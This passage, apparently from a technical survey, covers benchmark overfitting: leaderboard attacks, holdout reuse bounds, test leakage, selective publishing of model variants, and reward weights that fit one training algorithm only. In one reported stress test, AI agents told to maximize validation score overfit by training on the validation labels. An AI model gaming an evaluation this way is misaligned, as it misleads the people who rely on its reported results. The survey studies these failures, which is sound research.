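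An adversary can reach this rate. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on prediction contests in which participants submit a list of labels for the test items and a leaderboard shows how many are right. The attacker submits $k$ lists of coin flips, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes their majority vote on each item as the final entry. With 4,000 items, a kept list beats 50% by about 0.6 points on average, but the vote combines hundreds of these small advantages. By the normal approximation, 400 random lists are enough for a final score of about 57%, while the best single list would reach about 52%. Blum and Hardt ran the attack with 4,000 labels that the leaderboard scored and another 8,000 that it ignored. The leaderboard showed a strong improvement, but accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

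The same thing can happen to an analyst who isn't trying to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues generated data in which 10,000 attributes had no relation to the label. Their simulated analyst kept 500 attributes that correlated with the label in both the training data and a holdout set of 10,000 examples, then combined them in a classifier. On that holdout set, the classifier scored over 63%, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Each check was reasonable, but the analyst used the same holdout set to choose the attributes and to test their combination.

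A tuning team does something similar when it tries a dozen small changes to the reward, keeps every change that raised the score and trains a final model with all of them. Lucky gains carry over only if the final model gets the same problems right, and a reward weight gives very little control over individual answers. Tuning a handful of weights therefore exploits a test much less effectively than submitting labels does. The danger increases when people read individual failures and write new reward components in response. Reused benchmarks have generally shown far less overfitting than the adaptive worst case allows. But in one study that Schneider and colleagues review, larger validation sets reduced the overfitting caused by picking a winner, while overfitting caused by an adaptive optimizer could persist.

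### Counting the possible settings

The count of $(n+1)^{k-1}$ situations is far too high for a team that only adjusts a few numbers, because many situations lead to the same setting. A theorem by Dwork and colleagues accounts for this. If everything a team learned from the test reaches its final choice through a message with $M$ possible values, adaptive choice can raise the probability of a misleading result by at most a factor of $M$, no matter how many scores the team looked at.

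Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state the resulting bound for a score between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the score of every one of the $M$ possible settings lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. This is called a description-length bound because $\log_2 M$ is the number of bits needed to say which setting the team chose.

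Five weights with 100 possible levels each give $M = 100^5 = 10^{10}$. If $\delta = 0.05$, then $\ln(2M/\delta)$ is about 26.7, and the bound is 16 points for 500 items and 5 points for 5,000. Lowering the bound to one point would take about 134,000 items.

The bound depends only weakly on $M$. Because only the ratios between weights matter, the team could fix one weight at 1 and cut the number of settings to $10^8$. At 500 items, this would lower the bound from 16.3 points to 14.9. Even a single setting chosen in advance has a bound of 6.1 points.

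These numbers hold only if the team fixes the grid of settings before it sees any test score. It must also fix, without looking at the test, everything else that determines the trained model: the training data, code, starting checkpoint, number of steps and random seed. If it tries ten seeds per setting and picks the best, $M$ is ten times as large, and the bound at 500 items rises to 17.0 points. Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark score, as Mistral did for *Magistral*, also multiplies $M$. The starting model must not have memorized test items in pretraining either, since the test could then influence the result that way too.

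A new reward component that someone invents after reading failures isn't on the grid. One could instead count every possible written instruction, but the number is enormous. Allowing any text of up to 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 bounds the inflation at 62 points with 500 items, which is useless, and at 20 points with 5,000. Bertran and colleagues note that this count treats every string as equally likely, when useful instructions come from a much smaller set.

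Even with five weights, a team that trains 20 runs should expect far less than 16 points of inflation. The 16-point bound covers all ten billion settings at once, including the ones that nobody trained. If a team could train them all, and their errors were independent, the most inflated score would be about 14 points too high, so the bound would be close to the actual inflation. Real teams train only a tiny part of the grid, and models with neighbouring settings tend to get the same problems right, both of which reduce inflation. For 20 settings fixed in advance, the bound is 8.2 points, while the expected inflation is 4.1 points for independent errors and 2.9 for correlated ones. Part of that difference arises because the bound has to hold 95% of the time, while the expected inflation is an average.

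### The Ladder

A contest organizer can't list the possible entries in advance but can control what the leaderboard shows. Blum and Hardt's mechanism, the Ladder, compares each new score with the best so far. If the new score is better by a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded. Otherwise it shows the old best again, and the participant learns only that the new entry didn't beat it by the margin.

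This limits overfitting because very few histories are possible. With a margin of one point, for example, the best score can improve at most about 100 times, however many entries arrive, and the history is just which entries improved it and what score each received. Applying the union bound to these histories, Blum and Hardt prove that after $k$ entries the displayed best score stays within roughly $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the true best, up to a constant factor. Here $k$ appears only inside a logarithm, whereas with an ordinary leaderboard the error can grow like $\sqrt{k/n}$.

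The coin-flip attack gains little against the Ladder. Among 400 random lists, only six or seven on average beat every earlier list, so the attacker learns of that many useful lists instead of about 200. In Blum and Hardt's experiment, the remaining bias was no larger than expected from picking the best of $k$ random lists.

Bertran and colleagues use a stricter version of the Ladder that reports only whether each entry is an improvement. They allow 50 entries and at most seven improvements on a test of 5,000 items. The first entry always counts as an improvement, so by the seventh there are $\binom{49}{6}$, or about 14 million, possible histories of yes-or-no results. Their 95% guarantee allows an error of 2.4 points for the first improvement and 4.7 for the seventh. If the team saw all 50 exact scores, the same counting method would allow an error of about 20 points. On 500 items, the yes-or-no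 guarantee would allow 7.5 to 15 points, so the Ladder can't make up for a small test.

Blum and Hardt suggest that analysts who only check whether a new model is well above the previous best are in effect simulating the Ladder without meaning to, which would help explain why heavy reuse often does little harm. The gain has to be large enough, though. In a second version of the Ladder, it must exceed one standard error of the difference between the two scores. Round 4 of the invented example gained 1.5 points on 200 problems, where Wang's rule puts that standard error at about 3.2 points. If round 3 had been the best so far, the Ladder would have shown round 3's score again.

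The protection weakens when several people keep separate records. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. Several groups that tune against one benchmark and pool their findings are similar to one participant with several accounts.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, compares a model's score on the training set with its score on the holdout set. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst sees the holdout score with random noise added, and each such answer uses up part of a fixed budget. In the experiment with 10,000 meaningless attributes, Thresholdout prevented the false score of 63%.

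### Fresh data from the same source

All these results compare a model's score on $n$ items with the score it would get on unlimited further items from the same source, under the same grader. They do not measure the proxy gap. Using two million problems instead of 500 would reduce the bound for ten billion settings to about a quarter of a point, but it would not narrow the proxy gap.

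## Do heavily reused evaluations overfit in practice?

In theory, a team that keeps reusing one test can push its score far above the model's true performance, but researchers who have checked real benchmarks have mostly found much smaller gaps. They usually check by scoring old models on fresh data, and the hard part is making sure that the fresh data is no more difficult than the original.

### Rebuilt image tests

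By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years tuning image classifiers against ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for each by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, using the same image sources and labelling instructions. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

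The pattern of the losses doesn't fit overfitting. Later models had more years of tuning behind them, so overfitting should have made them lose the most. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and better models tended to lose less, since each extra point of accuracy on the old tests came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were harder. Small choices in building a test can change accuracy that much. The team made three versions of the new ImageNet test, which differed in how consistently human labellers had accepted each image as an example of its class, and average accuracy varied by 14 points between them.

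The slopes above 1 are weaker evidence than they seem, because a harder test spreads out models that were bunched near the top of the scale. Converting each accuracy into standard deviations on a normal curve adjusts for this. On that scale, the seven CIFAR-10 models listed in the paper's main text lose between 0.42 and 0.47, and the eight ImageNet models lose between 0.31 and 0.36. Old and new models lost about the same amount, as they would on a test that was harder for all of them, which suggests that overfitting grew little, if at all, over the years.

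It doesn't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, as Recht and colleagues acknowledged. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) narrowed this possibility by finding a flaw in how the new ImageNet images had been chosen. The replication had matched new images to old ones by the share of labellers who accepted the label, with about ten labellers per image. The new candidates came from a pool with many poor examples, so a candidate with a high share was more likely to have got it by luck, which is another case of the winner's curse.

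Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 labellers about each image, and the labellers accepted the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. Correcting for the bias reduced the unexplained drop from 11.7 points to 3.6 ± 1.5. Overfitting from a decade of reuse can account for at most that remainder, which also includes the effects of any other differences between the two sets.

### A hundred and twenty competitions

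Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, avoids the problem of matching difficulty because it normally splits each test set at random into a public part and a private part. Participants see their public score after every submission, and the private score decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

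In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was usually within two points, and it was positive about as often as negative. Five competitions had larger gaps, and all five had visible defects. One was not split properly at random, three had a public or private part of between 90 and 209 items, and the last had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people.

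Roelofs and colleagues did find traces of overfitting. In one of the most popular competitions, the public scores of the top 10% of submissions were about a point too high. The researchers also calculated how often a random split would produce gaps as large as those observed. Improbably large gaps were most common among the top submissions, less common among all submissions, and least common among teams' first attempts, as one would expect if participants were slowly adapting to the public scores. The effects were typically below one point, even though the busiest competition had 35,000 submissions.

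The study by Roelofs and colleagues is the best evidence that ordinary reuse does little harm, but it covers large tests. Among the four most popular accuracy competitions, the smallest public set had 3,171 items, and they suggest 10,000 as a reasonable minimum for a whole test set. They also measured how much scores were inflated but chose not to measure changes in rank, because near-ties change order by chance. A tuning team has to care about those near-ties because it keeps only one setting.

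### Overtuning in hyperparameter searches

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed the logs of seven large studies of hyperparameters, the settings that people fix before training, such as the learning rate. Each log contained the validation score that guided the search for good settings and a score on separate test data that the search did not use.

Let $\lambda^*_t$ be the setting with the best validation score after $t$ attempts, and let $\text{test}(\lambda)$ be a setting's error on the separate data. Relative overtuning is

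$$\frac{\text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})}{\text{test}(\lambda^*_1) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})}$$

The numerator is how much worse the final setting is than the best setting that ever led the search, and the denominator is the search's largest improvement over its first setting. If the first setting has an error of 30%, a later leader has 20% and the final choice has 22%, relative overtuning is (22 − 20)/(30 − 20), or 0.2. At a value of 1, the search has lost everything it gained, and above 1, the final setting is worse than the first.

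About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning. About 70% had a value below 0.1 and 90% below 1, so roughly one search in ten lost all its gains or ended up worse than it began. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches in which no leader improved on the starting point by more than 0.001 (on metrics that mostly run from 0 to 1), because the denominator would be zero or close to it. The severe cases are therefore about 6% of all searches, plus any excluded searches that finished below their starting point. The exclusions matter for reward tuning because a team may well be searching among settings that hardly differ.

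The seven studies behind the average also differed widely. One had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some overtuning and more than 15% had severe overtuning. To find out why, Schneider and colleagues modelled 14,400 searches of 500 random settings each. The odds of any overtuning were about half as high with 5,000 examples as with 500. They were almost 40% lower with repeated cross-validation, which averages over many splits of the data, than with a single validation set. They were five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear model. Longer searches also raised the odds, though the effect levelled off.

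The metric also mattered. When overtuning occurred, it was less than half as large with log loss, which takes account of the model's stated probabilities, as with accuracy, which only counts right and wrong answers. Language-model evaluations often resemble the worse conditions, with few examples and accuracy as the metric. The smallest datasets left only 100 examples for a single validation set, and the mathematics test in the invented four-round example has 200 problems and is scored by accuracy.

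### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues tested whether successful strategies have short descriptions, which would explain why reuse does so little harm. Human researchers can't forget what they have seen, so the team used agents built on Anthropic's model Claude, which start with no memory of earlier runs.

The experiment covered eight datasets, including tables, images, text and reward modelling, where a model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer. On each dataset, an agent called the explorer repeatedly edited a training script, trained a model and saw its validation score, for up to several hundred rounds. The models' scores on hidden holdout data stayed close to their validation scores on all eight datasets. Whenever the explorer reached a new best score, another agent compressed the strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, typically containing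 a network type, a learning rate and a batch size. A fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from only the prompt and the training data.

The fresh agents came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Doubling the prompt length did not change the number of successes. With an empty prompt, agents reached only about the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts conveyed the later improvements.

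In a second experiment, the explorer received only yes-or-no feedback from the stricter Ladder. It did as well as or slightly better than it had with full scores on all eight datasets. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points.

The 5% tolerance is loose. For a model with 94% accuracy, it allows a shortfall of almost five points, which is more than the inflation expected from picking the best of 20 equal runs on 500 problems. So successful reproduction can't rule out mild overfitting, and the agreement between validation and holdout scores is stronger evidence. But that comparison can also miss overfitting. For the public benchmarks, Bertran and colleagues mostly made the two sets by splitting the standard evaluation data in half. Claude has presumably learned from many papers whose methods were refined on all of that data, and any overfitting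 in what it learned would raise both scores equally.

They also ran a stress test designed to make the agents overfit. The agents could open the validation data, including the labels, and were told to maximize the validation score at all costs. Some tasks had much smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result. Fresh agents with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at each of those 38 checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64.

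In every task, however, the explorers had overfitted by training on the validation data. A short prompt can't pass on thousands of labelled examples, so these gains predictably disappeared. The stress test shows that compression exposes this kind of cheating, but not that it would expose a team that had merely picked a lucky run.

### Leaked test items

The difference between those two faults matters for language models, which train on much of the public internet and may have seen a benchmark's questions before anyone evaluates them. A larger test reduces the damage from selection, which can only exploit noise in the scores, but a model that has memorized the answers can score 100% on a test of any size.

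Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, deliberately created leakage by training very small models on the published test questions from nine of the ten parts of HELM-lite, a broad language-model benchmark. One model with 69 million parameters scored 98.0% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, while the best model on the leaderboard in May 2025 scored 95.6%. The small model scored zero on the general knowledge test, the only part it had not been trained on.

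Real cases are harder to diagnose. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. In 15 minutes, people solved slightly more problems from the new test, GSM1k, than from GSM8K, so GSM1k was probably no harder. The largest drops in model scores on GSM1k were about 8%. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's consistently scored lower on it, while the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, did about equally well on both tests.

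Leakage is more likely than selection among many models to have caused the largest drops. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 70% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Even picking the best of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would raise the reported score by only about four points. The models with larger drops also tended to assign a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K questions, as they would if they had memorized some of them. But the relationship was loose (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), so other causes probably contributed. Several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also did much worse on the new problems, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to gaming the benchmark. We can't tell from a drop in the score whether their developers trained on the questions or tried many variants and published the best.

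### Choosing among private variants

The clearest evidence of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating similar to those in chess. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some companies test many versions in private and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. (Many of the study's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.)

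Singh and colleagues measured the effect of noise by submitting the same model twice. The two copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. If the published margins of about 21 points are 95% intervals, each rating has a standard error of about 11, and chance could easily produce a 17-point gap between identical models. The best of 27 identical copies would then gain about 22 points on average by chance.

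They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. This gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters may really have preferred the higher-scoring one. If so, choosing it would be an improvement by the Arena's standard, though not necessarily for other uses. The paper also simulates the gain from private testing but reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another.

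In a separate experiment in the paper, the researchers raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, and its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. This kind of gain doesn't require leaked test answers, and testing on fresh Arena prompts wouldn't expose it, so it belongs with the proxy gap.

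Outsiders usually don't know how many variants of a model a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many undisclosed variants a developer could have tried before a published lead stopped counting as evidence. They examined 394 leads of one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by their average over six benchmarks. In 391 cases, the lead was too small to count as evidence even if the developer had tried only one model. One of the other three would stop counting as evidence if the developer had chosen from three or more variants.

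The answer depends on how similar the variants are, and Yang and Chen measured this on five models fine-tuned from the same small base model. With all the questions from two benchmarks pooled, the models' right and wrong answers had a typical correlation of 0.90. The correlation between their average scores was only 0.46. The average gives both benchmarks equal weight, but the smaller one, GSM8K, is much noisier and contributes 91% of the variance. MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions, contributes only 9%. A team that tunes against such an average is therefore mostly exploiting the noise of its smallest benchmark, and the inflation is about what the earlier calculation gave for a correlation of 0.5. (If fresh data means new MMLU subjects, and not just new questions, the correlation between the scores rises to 0.92.)

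### What carries over to reward weights

None of these studies involved tuning the reward in reinforcement learning. The closest parallel in everyday practice is probably in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2025), which describes people who try several ways of preparing their data, such as different treatments of missing values, and keep whatever improves the model. Many don't realize that this is a form of tuning, so they neither report it nor allow for it when they evaluate the result. Someone who adjusts a format bonus between training runs can easily make the same mistake.

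The small number of weights is a reason to worry less about overfitting. A setting such as 1, 0.05 and 0.3 fits easily into 32 tokens. Kaggle participants gained less than a point from overfitting in most cases, even though they could change anything about their models.

The evidence is less reassuring for small evaluations. The most encouraging results come from tests with thousands of items, but a reward-tuning team often watches only a few hundred problems, which is closer to Kaggle's outliers and the small datasets of Schneider and colleagues. On a test that small, the team would sometimes replace a good setting with a worse one, though the difference would usually be slight.

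Random variation in training weakens the parallel further. A Kaggle submission is a fixed list of predictions, so a large enough test shows which of two submissions is better. A set of reward weights produces a different model with every random seed. Suppose two settings both give about 60% accuracy, but one is a point worse when averaged over seeds. If seeds made no difference, the worse setting would get the higher score about 32% of the time on 500 problems and 2% of the time on 10,000. With the seed noise of 1.5 points assumed earlier, the chances are about 37% and 32%. Following the advice to use 10,000 examples would therefore barely help a team that ran each setting once.

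The experiments also did not measure how much a team would overfit if it read individual wrong answers and then rewrote the reward. In the main experiments of Bertran and colleagues, the explorers saw only scores and hardly overfitted. In the stress test, they could see every item and trained on the items directly. A team that reads wrong answers and rewrites the reward falls between these two cases, because it has seen the test questions but trains on other problems.

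## Do hand-tuned rewards stop working when the algorithm changes?

Reward weights that a team tunes with one training algorithm, learning rate and starting model may suit only that combination. A larger test set wouldn't reveal this, because the trained model really is good. The problem appears when someone changes the algorithm and keeps the reward.

Booth and colleagues, who also ran the survey of practitioners, made the most direct study of this. They call everything that determines training apart from the reward (the algorithm, its settings and the environment) a learning context. Let $M(r, D)$ be the average score on the real task after training with reward $r$ in the contexts $D$. A reward $r_1$ is overfit to the contexts $D_1$ if some other reward $r_2$ satisfies

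$$M(r_1, D_1) > M(r_2, D_1) \quad\text{and}\quad M(r_1, D) < M(r_2, D)$$

where $D$ is a wider range of contexts. In other words, $r_1$ wins where the designer tried it and loses on average elsewhere. A team that will never change its algorithm loses nothing by using such a reward. The people who should worry are those who reuse a reward, publish it with a benchmark or compare algorithms with it.

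### A grid world with four reward numbers

The experiments use Hungry Thirsty, a simulated 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps, and on each step the agent can move, eat or drink. The agent can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. Eating satisfies hunger for one step. Drinking at the water removes thirst, which returns with a 10% chance on each step. The score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back to the water.

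A reward function here is just four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. These are the ones that matter below:

| Reward function | Hungry and thirsty | Hungry only | Thirsty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task metric itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best at a discount factor of 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good with DDQN, bad with A2C | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One participant's reward | −0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

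Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1, discarded combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, and kept 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each reward function using Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of how good every action is in every state. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate, trained again and compared the two rankings of them.

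They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs of reward functions that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated ones give about 0. Tau was 0.04 to 0.12 between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and 0.11 between those for learning rates of 0.25 and 0.05. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.12 means that the better of two rewards in one context is also better in the other 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

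Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. They tested 107 reward functions written by participants in their user study, comparing Q-learning with three methods based on neural networks. DDQN estimates the value of each action and learns from stored experience. A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly, using only recent experience. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms, and 0.25 for the sixth, PPO and A2C, which are closely related.

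The third reward in the table shows how large the difference can be. Ten DDQN agents trained with it averaged 232,055 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes, out of a possible million, while ten A2C agents averaged 107. Booth and colleagues chose this reward because its gap was extreme, so luck had probably widened the gap. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap had shrunk by almost half but was still very large. It probably arises because the reward gives 0.2 for each step the agent is hungry but not thirsty, which the agent can collect by standing at the water and drinking. An A2C agent that discovers this early may seldom try anything else, whereas DDQN keeps taking some random actions and learning from the occasional meal in its stored experience.

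### Reasons for caution about the correlations

Because of three features of the experiment, these low correlations don't justify concluding that a ranking of rewards made with one algorithm is nearly useless for another.

The score adds up performance over the whole of training, so a reward that agents learn from slowly ranks low even if they end up just as good. Seed noise also lowers tau, because two batches of ten agents trained under identical settings wouldn't produce identical rankings. The paper gives no tau for that comparison, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the change of context. Noise can't explain all of it, though. The researchers retrained the most extreme cases 1,000 times, and agents trained on one reward averaged about 13,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99 and 94,000 at 0.8. The discount factor is also part of the goal, so changing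 it can change the best policy. At 0.5, a reward ten steps away is worth less than a thousandth of an immediate one.

The appendix also contains a more encouraging result. The second reward in the table won at a discount factor of 0.99. When the researchers retrained it at 0.5, it did about as well as the winner at that setting (roughly 101,000 against 99,000), and at 0.8 it beat the winner by 107,000 to 88,000. This reward ignores thirst and is the task metric multiplied by 0.55 and shifted down by 0.05. Since every episode lasts 200 steps, the shift takes the same total away from every policy. The plain task metric also came first of the 107 rewards with both PPO and A2C. The rewards that held up best when the settings or algorithm changed were therefore the ones without hand-added shaping, though a few winners are thin evidence and the second reward lost clearly to another one at the higher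 learning rate.

### Thirty people tune a reward

The user study gave 30 people an hour to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for Hungry Thirsty. Booth and colleagues call them experts, but 17 were PhD students and seven were undergraduates, and passing an in-depth class was enough to qualify. After the first 12 struggled, the remaining 18 got a 4 by 4 grid.

Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average. Almost all (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain task metric. 53% submitted a reward that failed to encode the task in at least one layout of the food and water, so an agent that maximized the reward there would do worse on the real task than it could have. Most of these failures were hard to notice. When the food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards were valid, compared with 47% when they were in opposite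 corners.

The main cause was that most participants (83%) graded each state separately. They reasoned roughly that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, so it gets 1, that being only hungry is a bit worse, so it gets a bit less, and so on. But the algorithm adds up rewards over time, so a mediocre state that the agent can stay in may be worth more than a good one that takes effort to reach.

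The last reward in the table is an example of this mistake. On the small grid, an agent that stays at the water and drinks collects about 0.5 per step. If the food is three steps away, going back and forth earns roughly 0.65 per step, because the agent spends around half its time eating. If the food is nine steps away, the agent often gets thirsty and turns back before it arrives, and the average drops to about 0.4. With the same four reward values, the agent does better by going back and forth in the first layout but by staying at the water in the second. The participant who wrote them had warned during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect rewards at the water. Only 30% of participants mentioned accumulation.

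The algorithm doesn't cause this error, since a perfect optimizer would also drink forever. To look for overfitting, the researchers retrained agents on every reward each participant had tried, using DDQN, PPO and A2C at standard settings. They counted a participant as having overfitted if any rejected reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 steps with any of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts, 15 met this criterion.

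The figure of 68% is probably too high. A margin of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes is only four steps per episode, and a participant with three rejected rewards had nine chances to be counted as overfitting. Averages over ten runs are also noisy, and the DDQN result fell by 93,000 on retraining. The test also left out the algorithm and settings that the participant had used, so it couldn't check whether the submitted reward was better there, as the paper's definition of overfitting requires. Someone who simply picked a bad reward would count as having overfitted. An appendix gives a stricter count, which includes only participants with a rejected reward that was better on average over all three algorithms. That was 11 of 24 participants (46%). This count is closer to the definition, but it still leaves out the participant's own setup.

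### Comparisons and ablations

If rewards do fit particular algorithms, many published comparisons are less fair than they look, because they test both methods with a reward that was tuned for only one of them. Suppose method A scores 80 with one reward and 70 with another, while method B scores 65 and 82. A's developers choose the first reward because A scores higher with it, run B with the same reward and report a win by 15 points. If they had tuned the reward for each method, B would have won by two points.

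An ablation, in which researchers remove one component of their method to see whether it helps, has the same weakness. They tuned the reward with the component in place, so performance may drop without it only because the reward was tuned to work with it. Booth and colleagues suggest defining two rewards, one that states the real task and one that researchers may tune for each algorithm. Researchers can then compare algorithms by their performance on the first. Knox and colleagues asked for a similar separation between true reward and shaping.

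A mix-up in a popular benchmark shows how much rewards can affect a comparison between algorithms. Meta-World has 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. At some point its maintainers replaced the reward functions without documenting the change. In a table published in 2024, a method called MOORE succeeded in 88.7% of attempts on a set of ten tasks, and an older method, SM, succeeded in 71.8%. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues reran both methods with both sets of rewards in *Meta-World+* (2025). SM scored 71.4% with the old rewards and 84.9% with the new ones, while MOORE scored 61.4% and 83.2%. The published lead of 17 points had come from comparing SM on the old rewards with MOORE on the new ones.

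Even if all the methods had been compared on the same version of the rewards, the results would have depended on which version was used. A third method, PaCo, trailed SM by 45 points with the old rewards and by 11 with the new. The three methods ranked in the same order with both, so the change mainly affected the size of the gaps between them. McLean and colleagues attribute the effect to scale. In one task, the old reward reached about 1,200 per step, while the new one reached at most 10. Methods that estimate values learn poorly when reward scales differ widely between tasks. MAML, which adjusts its policy directly, did about equally well with either version.

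*Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) found that algorithms ranked differently on two standard versions of a one-legged hopping robot. Two algorithms that matched or beat a third on one version earned no reward on the other. The versions also differ in the robot's joints and in whether a fall ends the episode, so the difference in reward may not be the cause.

Recent comparisons on simulated humanoids reach different conclusions about which algorithm is best. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) trained PPO and two algorithms that learn from stored experience, SAC and TD3, using the same reward and settings file. PPO got the highest return, about 1,530 against 1,260 and 1,080, which is partly why it became the benchmark's default. *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), whose default is a fast version of TD3, found that TD3 and SAC both beat PPO on its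 objective. The tasks differ, so both results may be right. But each study used a single reward for all its algorithms, so we can't tell from either whether the winning algorithm was better or just suited the reward better.

### Evidence from larger tasks

Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *FastTD3*, used their fast version of TD3 to train a simulated humanoid robot to walk, with a reward that earlier users had tuned for PPO. PPO produced a natural gait with this reward, but FastTD3 produced abrupt arm movements that would have been unusable on a real robot. With stronger penalties, FastTD3 learned to walk smoothly, but PPO trained slowly and walked too slowly to be useful. Each reward worked poorly with the other algorithm, as we would expect if rewards overfit to the algorithm they are tuned for, though the evidence is only a handful of gaits judged by eye. Seo and colleagues kept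 the reward tuned for PPO in nearly all their other experiments, which if anything put their own method at a disadvantage.

*Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, by Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), is the most systematic follow-up. On Lunar Lander, they trained PPO ten times on each combination of 100 values of a reward weight and 100 values of an algorithm setting. The best weight on distance changed a lot as the settings changed, while the best weight on tilting hardly moved and was usually near zero. So a reward can contain some weights that need retuning when the settings change and others that don't.

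They then let an automatic search tune the reward weights, the algorithm's settings or both, and retrained the winners with new random seeds. These are the median distances that a simulated humanoid walked:

| What the search tuned | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (default values) | 4,196 | 3,273 |
| Reward weights only | 4,464 | 5,284 |
| Algorithm settings only | 4,826 | 4,881 |
| Both | 5,433 | 6,033 |

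Tuning both together clearly helped on two of the four tasks. On the other two, which the default values already mostly solved, it generally added nothing. A team that tunes only its weights may miss better combinations on a hard task. But each search used as much compute as 80 to 133 full training runs, far more than most people could do by hand.

Some rewards still work when the algorithm changes. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had a language model write extra reward functions and extra descriptions of the agent's situation while training with TD3. Together, these still improved results when the researchers switched to PPO and SAC. This shows that the rewards were useful to other algorithms, but not that they were the best ones for them. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) judged each reward by its average over three algorithms, each with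 18 combinations of settings, to avoid favoring a reward that happened to suit one algorithm or combination.

Rewards learned from human preferences can also fail to transfer. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) note that researchers usually judge such a reward by the policy trained alongside it, and show that the same reward may fail to train a new policy from scratch.

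### Language models

Language-model teams often switch between algorithms that differ only in how they compute advantages, and even that difference can change a weight's effect. When Liu and colleagues rewarded brevity only in correct answers, GDPO with a length weight of 0.75 left about as many long responses as GRPO with a weight of 1.0. However, *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used a reward with five weighted components to train models to organize teams of AI agents, reports that the gains carried over to other training algorithms. Those algorithms are closely related, as are PPO and A2C, the only pair whose rankings agreed somewhat in Hungry Thirsty.

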